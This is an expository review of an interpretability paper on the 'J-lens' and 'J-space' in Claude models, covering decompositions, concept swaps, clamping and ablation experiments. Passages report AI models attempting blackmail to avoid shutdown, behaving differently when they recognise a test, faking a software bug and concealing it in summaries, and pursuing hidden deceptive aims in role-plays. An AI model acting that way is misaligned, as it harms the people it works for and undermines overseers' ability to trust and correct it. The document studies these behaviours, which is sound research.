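This affects how readers should interpret the J-space component. The span version assigns a thought about legs and a strong push away from saying "legs" to the same word, even though they are different states. It also captures at least as much of an activation as the cone version, because the cone lies inside the span. Gurnee and colleagues say they use the cone version, which allows only nonnegative coefficients, to split activations, and it is probably the intended one. But they also list "positive coefficients only" among possible refinements of the formal definition, so the choice isn't completely settled.

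### Random directions have cones too

The limit on $k$ keeps the J-space from being the entire stream. It doesn't show that the J-space is special, because the same method works for any set of vectors, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. Someone could draw 100,000 random directions, assign a token to each at random, and still get a proper subset of the stream. They could then split every activation into a component in that subset and a remainder.

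Even a random set of directions would capture a noticeable share of an activation's squared length. The best of 100,000 random directions has a cosine of about 0.07 with the activation, and the squared cosines of the best 25 average around 0.0035. Random directions barely overlap, so their shares roughly add up, to about 9%. A decomposition into 25 labeled directions that accounted for 9% of an activation would therefore be no better than chance. Gurnee and colleagues allow for this, and their ceiling of 10% for the J-space is the amount beyond what a random set of the same size explains.

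Some information is easier to read from a random subspace than from the J-space. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the J-space carries information about who did what to whom. They wrote sentences in which the same people swap roles, so that a doctor treats someone in one version and is treated in the other. They then trained linear probes, which classify an activation using a weighted sum of its numbers, to tell the roles apart. On three open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, the probes were nearly perfect on the whole activation, but they did worse on the J-space component alone than on a random subspace of matched rank.

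The random subspace used as a control, however, keeps a little of any information that is spread widely through the activation. The J-space component keeps only what a short list of words can express. The result counts against the idea that all the important content goes into the J-space, but it also suggests that the J-space differs from an arbitrary subspace, which would have matched the control.

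Gurnee and colleagues also propose a way to tell whether two candidate spaces are really the same. For each activation $x$ that the model produces, they compute its distance to space $\mathcal{F}$ and its distance to space $\mathcal{G}$. They then average the squared difference and take the square root:

$$\Delta(\mathcal{F}, \mathcal{G}) = \sqrt{\text{mean}_x \big( d_\mathcal{F}(x) - d_\mathcal{G}(x) \big)^2}$$

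If this is close to zero, they count the two spaces as close, even when the sets of vectors that define them share no members. The idea is attractive because it makes the space independent of its labels, so a set of SAE features could define the same space as a set of tokens.

But the measure can also be zero for spaces that capture different things. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the horizontal axis of a plane and $\mathcal{G}$ the vertical axis, and suppose that every activation is a positive multiple of $(1, 1)$. Each activation is then equally far from both axes, so $\Delta$ is zero. Yet the axes meet only at the origin, and each captures the component of the activation that the other misses. Matching errors therefore don't establish that two methods have found the same workspace.

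Evidence that the J-space is special has to come from how the model uses these directions. Relevant tests include editing probes obtained without the lens and comparing the J-lens vectors with rotated or random copies.

### What a token label says about a vector

The objection is also weak on format, because a word label on every coordinate doesn't make the content linguistic. The J-lens could print "21" for a number that the model stored as a point on a circle.

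Two attempts to apply the J-lens use a token more as an index for a vector than as a piece of English. *J-Comm* (2026) presents a method for passing internal states between models. Each model has its own vector for a given token at a given layer, and the token's number in the vocabulary only identifies the coordinate. In *J-CoT*, the same holds between two layers of one model. A coefficient on "spider" keeps that label when it moves to another layer, but the method rebuilds the activation from the second layer's "spider" vector, which points in a different direction.

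Any set of vectors that spans the space can express any activation exactly, so being able to describe an activation with word vectors doesn't show that it is word-like. The number of vectors required might be better evidence. If it takes far fewer word vectors than random vectors to approximate an activation equally well, then the word vectors match something about how the model arranges its information. By this test, Claude's workspace layers contain some word-like structure, since about 25 J-lens vectors approximate activations there better than random vectors do. The test gives no reason to call the rest of the activation, which is most of it, word-like.

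### Measuring a concept and adding it

Another difficulty with treating J-lens vectors as the components of a thought is that a direction suited to measuring an activation may not be suited to building one. The J-lens uses each vector to score how strongly an activation favours a token, whereas the J-space uses the same vectors as components that add up to an activation.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out how the two jobs relate at the point where a model chooses its next word. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts as directions. Their model of next-word prediction is the standard one, in which the probability of word $y$ after text $x$ depends on a dot product:

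$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)\big)$$

Here $\gamma(y)$ is the word's unembedding row, and $\lambda(x)$ is the vector that represents the text. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) states that $\lambda(x)$ is the output of the last layer at the last token.

Park and colleagues define a concept as something that can change while everything else stays the same, such as male to female. A concept has an output-side direction if the difference between unembedding rows is parallel for every pair of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". It has an input-side direction if changing only that concept in the text, as from "He is the monarch of England" to "She is the monarch of England", always moves $\lambda$ in the same direction.

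Park and colleagues proved that the output-side direction is the right one for measuring a concept. If the next word must be either "king" or "queen", the log-odds between them are proportional to the dot product of $\lambda$ with that direction. The input-side direction is the right one for steering, because adding it to $\lambda$ changes the target concept without changing independent concepts. This requires the input-side direction for a concept to be perpendicular to the output-side directions of all concepts that can vary independently of it.

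The two directions for a single concept can therefore be far apart. Suppose, again in a plane, that the output-side direction for male-to-female is $(1, 0)$ and the one for English-to-French is $(1, 1)$. Adding $(1, 0)$ to the text vector raises the female score by 1, but it also raises the French score by 1, because the two directions are not perpendicular. To raise the female score by 1 without changing the French score, we have to add $(1, -1)$, which is 45 degrees away from the direction that measures gender.

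We can now split $(1, -1)$ into nonnegative amounts of the two measuring directions, as the J-space decomposition does with J-lens vectors. The nearest point in their cone is $(1, 0)$, which has half the squared length of $(1, -1)$. The other half goes into the remainder, even though the activation contains only gender. So some of the large remainder in real models could be the same concepts measured with mismatched directions, rather than other content, though how much is unknown.

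Park and colleagues also found a way to bring the two kinds of direction together. They replace the ordinary dot product with another one, the causal inner product, under which independent concepts are perpendicular:

$$\langle a, b \rangle_C = a^\top M b$$

Multiplying an output-side direction by $M$ then gives the input-side direction for the same concept, provided that there are enough independent concepts to form a basis. In the example, the matrix

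$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns $(1, 0)$ into $(1, -1)$ as required. For a real model, they estimate $M$ as the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows. Other choices would also satisfy their conditions, and they say they have no principle for picking one.

A new dot product is needed because training doesn't determine the ordinary one. If someone multiplies all the unembedding rows by an invertible matrix and applies the matching inverse to the text vectors, every prediction stays the same, but the angles between concepts change. Claims about the "nearest" point in the J-space, or about a percentage inside it, rely on ordinary distance. The problem is probably less severe in the middle layers, where the model's normalisation step uses ordinary length, so the same change would alter the model's behaviour.

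The theorems hold under their assumptions, but the evidence that real models have this geometry is disputed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that much of the literature assumes linear representations to justify linear tools. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on LessWrong, presents evidence that the perpendicular directions Park and colleagues observed appear almost everywhere, including between concepts that should not be independent. If so, finding perpendicular directions doesn't confirm that the new dot product reflects meaning.

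The theory's reliance on pairs is another restriction, because a word like "spider" has no natural opposite in the way that "king" has "queen". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to features without natural opposites, such as whether a text is about an animal.

### Why concepts might line up with output directions

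At the last layer, a model's concepts must have some link to its output words, because only dot products with the unembedding rows affect the prediction. Nothing forces such a link in the middle layers, so we need to explain why a lens derived from output words finds usable intermediate results there.

Neel Nanda offers one in his commentary on the Anthropic paper, starting from the need for shared storage. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up facts such as basketball and Chicago at the word "Jordan", before the later text shows which of them are relevant. Many earlier parts of the network might supply "basketball", and many later parts might use it. It is efficient for all of them to use the same direction, much as programmers agree on a common interface. A fact that only one part of the network writes and only one other part reads doesn't need the common direction, and might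 not use it.

This explains why a shared direction would exist, but not why it should be related to the output. Nanda's answer is that one common use of the concept "basketball" is to output the word. In some texts the word comes next, and in others the model carries the concept forward and outputs the word later. Averaging an activation's effect on present and future outputs should therefore pick out something close to the shared direction.

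He also suggests how training could produce the alignment. Different parts of the network have to use the same direction, but almost any direction would work. Each training example involves only a few of these parts and shifts the direction somewhat arbitrarily. If the shifts favor the output direction even slightly on average, that bias accumulates while the arbitrary shifts largely cancel. As an invented example, suppose each update moves the direction by 1 unit at random and by 0.01 units toward the output direction. After $n$ updates, the random part has grown to about $\sqrt{n}$ and the consistent part to $0.01n$. They are equal after 10,000 updates, at 100 units each. After a million, the consistent part is ten times larger.

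Nanda doesn't expect the match to be exact. Many models split numbers into single digits, for example, but he thinks they probably still have one direction for twenty-two. In his view, the J-lens approximates a store of concepts that exists independently of the lens, and it will miss some of those concepts.

*Spectral Principal Paths* (2025) proposes a mechanism that also involves an average Jacobian. In this theory, a concept starts as a direction in the input, and each layer's average Jacobian carries it forward to the next. For the direction to survive, the average Jacobian must amplify it clearly more than competing directions, and the disturbances from particular contexts must not line up with one another. The theory makes it plausible that a single averaged matrix could track a concept through many layers. But it traces concepts forward from the input and doesn't by itself explain why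 they should align with the output rows.

Gurnee and colleagues attribute the format mainly to the model's output, but suggest that the input may matter too. A language model both receives and produces tokens, so it can use one format for both, whereas people have to translate sights and sounds into movements. The two explanations would be easiest to separate in a model that takes images as input but produces only text. If the output alone shapes the format, such a model should still represent the contents of images along word directions.

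Each of these accounts either came after the result it explains or addresses a more general question. They make it less surprising that concepts line up with output directions, but they are about as consistent with a loose alignment as with a tight one.

### What the objection rules out

The objection refutes the strict version of the claim that reasoning has a separate place. In the layers where the J-space has coherent content, its vectors span the stream, so it is not a lower-dimensional subspace. The limit on $k$ makes it a proper subset, but the same limit would do so for any list of vectors, so this is not evidence of a separate place. The looser version could still be true, because the network's weights might act differently on these directions than on others. Only examining the weights can settle that.

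The objection rules out the J-space as evidence that the model reasons in a wordless format, because the J-space is a set of word directions. The model could still reason without words, either in the remainder or even in the J-space component, if the word labels there describe that reasoning badly.

Taking directions from the vocabulary doesn't weaken the claim that models take unwritten steps. The "spider" coordinate comes from the output vocabulary, but changing it still changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6.

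## What happens when the unspoken steps are changed

To find out whether the model needed "spider" to get to 8, researchers can change "spider" in the middle of the forward pass and see what happens to the answer. Finding the word in a readout doesn't establish that the model needed it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports many experiments of this kind, some much more convincing than others.

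### How a swap works

Suppose an activation consists of three numbers, (3, 1, 5). The first is the amount in the "spider" direction, the second is the amount in the "ant" direction, and the third represents everything else. A lens-coordinate swap exchanges the first two numbers and leaves the third unchanged, which gives (1, 3, 5).

In a real model, the two directions are not axes and usually aren't perpendicular. Gurnee and colleagues place the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V$ and compute

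$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c), \qquad c = V^{+} h$$

Here $c$ holds the activation's two coordinates and $\sigma$ swaps them. The pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ finds how much of each vector to combine to get as close as possible to the activation. Taking a dot product with each vector instead would count their overlap twice. For example, if the vectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), an activation made from 3 units of the first and 1 unit of the second is (3.6, 0.8). Its dot products with the two vectors are 3.6 and 2.8, but the pseudoinverse recovers 3 and 1.

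Writing $v_s$ and $v_t$ for the "spider" and "ant" vectors, the change that the swap makes simplifies to

$$(c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s)$$

The swap moves the activation from "spider" toward "ant" by a distance that depends on how much more "spider" than "ant" it contained. If it contained hardly any "spider", the swap does almost nothing. This matters because some concepts are much harder to swap than others.

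### Redirecting an answer

On the spider prompt, Gurnee and colleagues apply the swap at every token position, and the model answers 6, the number of legs on an ant. If the swap had only made the model more likely to say "ant", it would have answered "ant", so later layers must have used the new animal to produce the number of legs.

Another example involves planning a rhyme. Claude follows the line "The soldier marched into the night," with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens already shows "fight" at the start of the second line. Swapping "fight" for "light" at that point makes Claude end the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the word before the rhyme changes too. Neel Nanda points out in his commentary that the model must be using the planned rhyme to work out which word would naturally come before it.

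Nanda also finds a less familiar example particularly compelling. The prompt lists past choices between A and B, ending with A, and tells Claude that the last outcome made it happy or sad. Claude has to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then answer with a single letter. At the period that ends the prompt, the lens shows words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping the directions for these words between the two versions reverses both answers. Nanda sees no good reason for a period to carry this information unless the model uses it to choose a letter. However, the prompt names both strategies, so the intermediate step is not strictly unspoken.

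Individual examples could succeed by chance, so Gurnee and colleagues also tested 50 factual questions that, like the spider question, each need two steps. They replaced the intermediate answer with a random alternative of the same kind and counted a success only if the model's top prediction became the final answer that fits the alternative. The swap succeeded on 54% of the questions for Claude Haiku 4.5, and on 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Merely damaging the activation would rarely produce these results, because each success requires one particular wrong answer. With only 50 questions, the gap between Haiku and the larger models could be partly due to chance.

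Gurnee and colleagues credit Li and colleagues with a close precedent for redirecting two-step answers. Li and colleagues used the logit lens to identify the intermediate entity in middle layers, then changed the answer by making edits along the decoded directions. In all three Claude models, edits along J-lens directions changed the answer substantially more often than edits along logit lens or tuned lens directions.

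### Is the answer smuggled in with the intermediate?

The "spider" direction might contain some "8", and the "ant" direction some "6". If so, the swap would insert the answer directly, and the model would not need a second step.

Nanda describes a subtler version. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might detect a general "Frenchness" and, in parallel, detect that the question asks for a capital. Adding the two could give Paris without the model identifying France and then looking up its capital. Swapping "France" for another country would still change the answer, because it would replace the Frenchness.

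Gurnee and colleagues tested for smuggling by comparing swaps of the intermediate with swaps of the answer at different depths. If both swaps worked through the same ingredient, they should take effect in the same layers. In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier than the answer swap at the median. Nanda accepts this as evidence against both versions of the objection. But in his team's reproduction on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts, so the shortcut may still explain some cases.

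Arithmetic gives better evidence, because the same number can be put into different steps. On the earlier prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Gurnee and colleagues swapped each of the intermediate results, 21 and 42, for 63 in Sonnet 4.5:

| Swap | Answer implied by the remaining steps |
|---|---|
| 42 becomes 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 |
| 21 becomes 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 |
| "doubled" becomes "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 |

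Each swap raised the implied answer from a negligible probability to the top prediction. The model applied whichever steps were left after the swap. If the "63" direction simply carried an answer with it, both swaps should have produced the same answer, but they produced different ones.

The researchers also found the same order of steps without using the J-lens. In Opus 4.5, they averaged activations over many prompts in which the first sum had some other value, subtracted the average for prompts in which it was 21, and added the difference at a single layer. This changed the final answer only at around 71% of the model's depth. The same kind of edit to 42 worked at around 79%, and the edit to 49 worked only in the last few layers. Each number reaches the top of the J-lens readout at the same depth where editing it works. Nanda gives this agreement particular weight because the edits don't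 use the lens.

### Changing a thought or changing what gets said

Every J-lens vector makes a word more likely on average, so an edit along one could work simply by making the model more or less likely to write that word. This explanation doesn't fit the two-step questions, where the swapped word never appears in the answer. The explanation is much more plausible when the model writes at length before it acts.

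In one test, Claude acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", Claude attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. They conclude that Claude had refrained partly because it recognized the test.

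But the same edit also changed Claude's written reasoning, which called the scenario a test in 71% of runs without the edit and 3% with it. Nanda suggests that the edit may simply have stopped Claude from writing this down, which could then have changed the rest of the text, including the decision. He still expects the unwritten thought to have some effect of its own, but this experiment can't separate that from the effect of the written reasoning it would normally lead to.

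Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that imply a concept without naming it, such as a description of a trip with croissants and the Louvre, which implies France. They asked Claude to name either the country or any other country. Removing the "France" direction from the late workspace layers made Claude less likely to say "France" under both instructions, as we would expect if the removal simply suppressed the word.

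Removing the direction for a concept, such as France, from the early workspace layers had almost no effect on Claude's ability to name it. But when Claude was supposed to avoid the concept, it failed about five times as often as before. Removing a different concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect. These results suggest that Claude needs to represent France in order to avoid it, since just suppressing the word should have made Claude less likely to say it. The experiment used 63 items, all chosen because Claude normally handled both instructions well.

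### Probes built without the lens

All the swaps so far have a circularity problem. The J-lens selects directions that affect the model's output, so we should expect editing them to affect the output. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, raise a related doubt in the external commentary on the paper. They observe that the J-lens can be expected to pick out directions with large internal effects, so their unusual influence doesn't show that they belong to one cohesive mechanism.

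To address the circularity, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each intermediate without using the lens. For China, for example, they collected prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different questions about it. They averaged the activations on these prompts and subtracted the average over all the intermediates in the experiment. The resulting direction, called a probe, represents China in general. Because the questions vary, the probe should contain little of any one answer.

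They then split each probe into a J-space component, built from 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component typically accounts for only 10 to 15% of the probe's variance. If the concept the model reasons with were spread evenly through the probe, swapping the remainder should work much better than swapping the J-space component.

On 90 two-step questions, swapping the J-space component changed the answer to the intended alternative 61% of the time. The figure was 60% for swapping the J-lens vectors and 28% for swapping the remainder. With 90 questions, chance could shift each figure by about 10 points in either direction, too little to explain the gap between 61% and 28%.

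This answers part of the circularity objection. The probe can be built without the J-lens, and the small part of it that lies along word directions has more effect than the large part that doesn't. However, the lens still determines how the probe is split. It favours directions with strong average effects on the output, so the J-space component might have more effect simply because it contains the most influential parts of the probe. A useful comparison would be to split the probe along other influential directions that don't correspond to words.

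The remainder could also do badly because an average over prompts about China picks up anything else those prompts have in common, such as their topics or phrasing. The model may never use these shared features to answer the question. The remainder's poor result is therefore weak evidence that the model stores useful information about China there and then ignores it.

### What clamping can establish

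A success rate of 28% is still high for something outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that the remainder was working indirectly, with later layers using it to compute the new country and write it into the J-space. To test this, they swapped the remainder while clamping the J-space coordinates of the original intermediate to their values from the undisturbed run. They clamped the coordinates of the words in the probe's J-space component, plus the intermediate's own name if it wasn't already included. The success rate fell from 28% to 6%.

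They conclude that the J-space component mediates the reasoning, even though most of the variance lies outside it. The drop is large, but clamping both blocks an indirect route and keeps the original country at full strength along many directions. A swap toward France therefore has to compete with an activation that still contains all of its original word-like content about China.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose the model answers with whichever country has more support in the late layers, and China normally gets 2 units from the word coordinates and 1 from the remainder. Swapping the remainder gives its 1 unit to France. Suppose the swap also causes later layers to reduce China's support from the word coordinates to 0.5. France then wins 1 to 0.5, and the answer changes. Clamping the word coordinates keeps China's support from them at 2, so China wins 2 to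 1. The swap now fails every time, even though the remainder still directly supplies a third of the support.

The 6% therefore means that the remainder is rarely enough on its own to change the answer, though it may still contribute. Clamping might also remove information the model needs for the new answer, because the clamped words can include general ones relevant to both countries. Clamping the same number of unrelated words would show how much of the drop comes from holding so many coordinates fixed.

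This experiment comes closer than the other swap experiments to testing whether reasoning has a separate place in the activation. If it did, edits outside that place should fail even without clamping. They succeed more than a quarter of the time, so the result fits reasoning divided between parts of the activation better than reasoning confined to one part.

### The same split for verbal report

Gurnee and colleagues ran a parallel test on what the model can report. They asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Claude answered "Soccer", but when they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby", it answered "Rugby". For the version without the lens, they recorded the activation just before Claude answered a request to talk about a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result as before, but with 16 J-lens vectors. The J-space component accounted for a median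 of only 6 to 7% of the variance.

| What the researchers swapped | Two-step questions: intended answer ranks first | Verbal report: intended word in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% | 88% |
| J-space component | 61% | 59% |
| Remainder | 28% | 5% |
| Remainder, with clamping | 6% | 0% |

The split is much sharper for report than for reasoning. A working lens should produce this difference, because its vectors are defined as those that lead the model to say particular words. The two-step result is therefore more informative about reasoning, even though its split is smaller.

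The researchers rescaled all the edits in the report experiment to the same size. The J-space component has 6.5% of the variance and therefore about 25% of the original vector's length, while the remainder has about 97%. Making them equal strengthens the J-space component almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The experiment shows that an edit of a given size works much better along word directions, but it doesn't show how much each part contributes at its natural size.

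In a second version, the researchers told Claude that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, asked it to report what it noticed, and injected a concept while it read the question. With the "lightning" vector, Claude reported lightning at the right point in its answer and not before. The J-space component of a concept worked nearly as well as the J-lens vector. The rest of the concept vector produced few reports even at several times the strength, so its size alone doesn't explain why it failed.

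### One swap, many questions

If a model has a shared representation of France, one edit to it should change the answers to many different questions. Gurnee and colleagues replaced Claude's representation of France with that of China as it answered questions about France's capital, language and continent. With the same swap each time, Claude gave the capital, language and continent of China.

The word "France" is in the prompt, so this experiment tests reuse rather than hidden intermediate steps. The swap happens in the middle layers, well after the model has processed the word. A sceptic could still call it a late change to the input, but several different computations must be able to use that change.

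The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each kind. The intended answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials (40%). Doubling the strength of the change, which would turn (3, 1, 5) in the earlier example into (−1, 5, 5), raised this to 101 trials (53%).

These averages combine very different success rates. At normal strength, country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and number swaps in none of 48. The other 34 successes were month and animal swaps, mostly months. When a swap failed, Claude usually gave the correct answer for the original word and ranked the intended answer lower.

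The best predictor of success was how strongly the original concept's direction was present before the swap. This partly follows from the formula, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the model relies on the direction. The size of the edit is proportional to $c_s - c_t$, so when the original concept is weak, the swap barely changes the activation. Such a failure doesn't show whether the model would have responded to a larger edit, and the 25 extra successes at double strength suggest that it sometimes would.

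Nanda expects J-lens vectors to be noisy approximations of the directions that models use. A swap along an approximate direction moves only part of the concept, and doubling its strength to compensate also increases the error. He thinks this noise is a bigger problem for interventions than for readouts. Some of the failures at both strengths may therefore come from the tool rather than the model.

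Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the numbers. Claude may compute with small integers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that don't match the number tokens. The results from the arithmetic prompt complicate both explanations. Swapping 21 and 42 worked, but swapping 4 and 17, the numbers that produce 21, had essentially no effect, and swapping the 7 had a partial effect. Computed results may appear along word directions more reliably than numbers the model only has to take from the prompt, but two experiments with such different prompts are not enough to establish this.

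The vocabulary certainly explains some failures. "Tchaikovsky" takes several tokens, so it has no J-lens vector, and editing the vector for its first fragment doesn't change answers about him. The researchers built a substitute vector from activations at the ends of passages where the whole word comes next. When they used it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven in a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, Claude's answer changed from "Russian" to "German", so the intermediate step was present and could be edited even though the ordinary J-lens had no vector for it.

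### Removing the J-space across fourteen tasks

Swaps test one concept at a time, so to see what depends on the J-space in general, Gurnee and colleagues removed much of its content at once. At each position, over a range of layers, they deleted the activation's components along the ten most active J-lens vectors. They left in place the components for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the edit would not simply block the answer. The light, medium and heavy versions of the edit covered different numbers of layers.

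Sonnet 4.5 normally answers almost all two-step questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to near zero under the heavy version of the treatment. The same treatment changed its next-token predictions on ordinary text far less. The predictions that did change tended to depend on an unstated inference about the context, such as the nationality of the botanist a species is named after.

They then ran a battery of fourteen tasks:

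| Effect of removing J-space content | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even in the heavy version | Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, copying an answer from a passage (SQuAD), judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) |
| Sonnet 4.5 falls well below an undamaged Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions, trivia questions, analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher, summaries, translation, sonnets |
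| Depends on whether Claude writes out its steps | School maths problems (GSM8K), with and without written reasoning |

The maths problems are the most relevant to unwritten steps. Claude held up much better when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer immediately. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Claude can then write down what it would otherwise have to keep in the J-space. This reading is natural because the two conditions use the same problems and differ mainly in where Claude can keep intermediate results.

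The results on the other tasks are harder to interpret. The researchers say that performance held up on tasks that need only shallow classification, comparison or recall, and dropped on tasks that build on inferred content. But it held up on MMLU, which includes difficult questions, and dropped on trivia questions, which often need only a single fact. Another pattern fits about as well: performance held up when Claude could choose between given options or copy text from the prompt, and dropped when it had to come up with the words itself.

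On that reading, the edit may impair Claude's ability to retrieve words as much as its ability to reason. The edit spares the ten most likely next tokens, which protects the next word of a sonnet but not a rhyme planned for the end of the line. A direct test would be to ask Claude the same trivia questions with and without answer options. If the options restored its performance, the problem would be in producing the answer.

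Dehaene and colleagues describe preliminary results from a cleaner test. Claude reads sequences in which the first word determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". Removing J-space content impaired the prediction when other words separated the first and last words, but not when the two were adjacent. Claude must produce the same word in both cases, so a general difficulty with producing words would not explain the difference. The impairment more likely involves carrying information across the gap, though carrying one word forward is much simpler than making a two-step inference.

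### Training the model on reflections it never writes

If a model reasons with representations of things it could say, then teaching it to say something in one situation might change how it reasons in another. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5. They took ten thousand tasks, stopped the model partway through each, and asked it to reflect, for example on what principles it should be considering. They then trained it to answer with a short reflection based on Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The training covered only the text of these reflections, not how to act in the tasks.

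At test time, nobody asked the model to reflect, and it didn't write any reflections. One test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and faked one. The model had to summarise its progress in each. A grader scored each summary from 0, for openly admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. The average fell from 0.25 before training to 0.07 after.

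Words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" also became more prominent in the J-lens readout before the model began its summary. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 of these words, the trained model's score went back up to 0.22. Removing the same directions from the untrained model left its score at 0.25, so the edit doesn't make every model less honest.

Nanda likes the technique but doesn't consider it much evidence for the paper's main claims, because many theories about how language models work could have motivated it. For instance, if training on honest reflections just makes a model more inclined to be honest, the fall from 0.25 to 0.07 would happen even without a J-space. The return to 0.22 is more specific evidence, because it links the improvement to particular word directions. But the summaries are text, so removing those directions could also have made it harder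 for the model to write an open admission. The untrained model made fewer such admissions, so the edit could remove fewer of them.

A second test gave weaker support. In 100 role-plays, the model's instructions contained a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating a client's legal risk. Training lowered the average deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing 63 word directions raised it to 0.23. But removing them also raised the untrained model's score, from 0.38 to 0.48, so the trained model's advantage shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25. That leaves about three quarters of the advantage unexplained by those directions.

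## Whether the word directions stand apart in geometry and weights

Editing a word direction can change an answer even if the network's structure treats that direction like any other. The J-space is not a separate place by the strict standard, because its vectors span the stream. It meets the looser standard only if the network's weights handle word directions differently from other directions. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such a difference in several ways, but most of their measurements use the J-lens at some stage, so those results could reflect how the lens works rather than how Claude works.

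### Three bands of layers

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens vectors at different depths using centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each layer, they computed how similar every token's vector is to every other token's, then measured how well these similarities agree between layers. The similarities agree within each of three blocks: an early block covering roughly the first third of the model, a long middle block from about 38% to 92% of the depth, and a short late block. The middle block makes up the workspace layers. The boundaries look sharper than they are because the researchers sampled only 25 layers, and in some models the change is more gradual.

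CKA ignores rotation, so the table of similarities would stay the same if the next layer rotated all the vectors together. The middle block therefore shows that the relations between words persist, but "spider" may still point in a different direction at each layer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) has the same limit, since it reports that language and vision models agree on this geometry approximately up to a rotation. This agreement suggests that the pattern isn't peculiar to text models, but it doesn't distinguish the word directions from other directions in the same stream.

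Other statistics change at about the same depths:

| Statistic | First third | Middle band | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top lens words include the model's next token | Almost never | Slowly rises | Jumps |
| Excess kurtosis of the scores (high when a few tokens score far above the rest) | Near zero | High | Falls |
| How often the same word stays on top at nearby positions | Near chance | Highest | Falls toward chance |
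| Share of the stream's dimensions that the J-lens vectors occupy | Small | Large | Larger still |

The third row is the most informative about reasoning, since a word that stays at the top as the text continues probably isn't just a response to the current token. But every row depends on what the lens can detect. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that in the early band, Claude could have no verbal content or the lens could be missing it. The second explanation is at least partly right in other models, where the R-lens detected "Japan" at a layer where the J-lens detected nothing.

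The late boundary also partly results from the method. Few layers remain near the output, so the average Jacobian approaches the identity matrix and the readout has to approach the model's own prediction. A model with no workspace would also show this kind of late band.

### Blending two countries

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for the 38% boundary without using the lens. When a model reads a token, it first looks up the token's embedding, the vector that enters the first layer. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", the researchers replaced the embedding of the missing country with a blend of two countries, A and B:

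$$e = (1 - \alpha)\, e_B + \alpha\, e_A$$

At $\alpha = 0$ Claude reads country B, and at $\alpha = 1$ it reads country A. Ordinary text never produces the inputs in between. The experiment used 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences, moved $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in each, and recorded the activation at the blended position in every layer.

They then measured how far along the line from pure B to pure A the activation lies. If $h_\alpha$ is the activation for a given blend, its position is

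$$s = \frac{(h_\alpha - h_0) \cdot (h_1 - h_0)}{\|h_1 - h_0\|^2}$$

The value of $s$ is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A at every layer. If the layers passed the blend along unchanged, an input with $\alpha = 0.4$ would give an $s$ of about 0.4.

That is roughly what happens in the early layers. From about 38% of the depth onward, $s$ instead stays near 0 or 1 and jumps from one to the other at some threshold value of $\alpha$. Even with the most ambiguous blends, the values of $s$ for individual prompts cluster toward 0 and 1.

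The formula for $s$ contains neither the Jacobian nor the unembedding, so the lens doesn't create this boundary. Something in Claude's processing changes at about the depth where the readouts become coherent, but the change could be spread over several layers. In an invented example, if each layer turned $s$ into $3s^2 - 2s^3$, which moves it slightly toward 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, an $s$ of 0.4 would become 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03 over five layers. A series of ordinary layers can therefore produce a sharp choice between countries without any special point of entry.

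The experiment is also better evidence for a stage of processing than for a separate part of the activation, because its main measurement uses the whole activation, and the J-space carries only a small part of that. In the earlier two-step questions, the J-space component of a probe for a country accounted for only 10 to 15% of the probe's variance. If the J-space share of the difference between two countries is similar in this experiment, most of what switches lies outside the J-space.

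Gurnee and colleagues repeated the measurement using only the part of the activation along the two countries' J-lens directions. The pattern was similar, though the sharp switch developed somewhat sooner and the results clustered more strongly at the two ends. In the J-lens readout, the names of unblended countries became readable well before the boundary at 38% of the depth, and only the most ambiguous blends took until then to appear.

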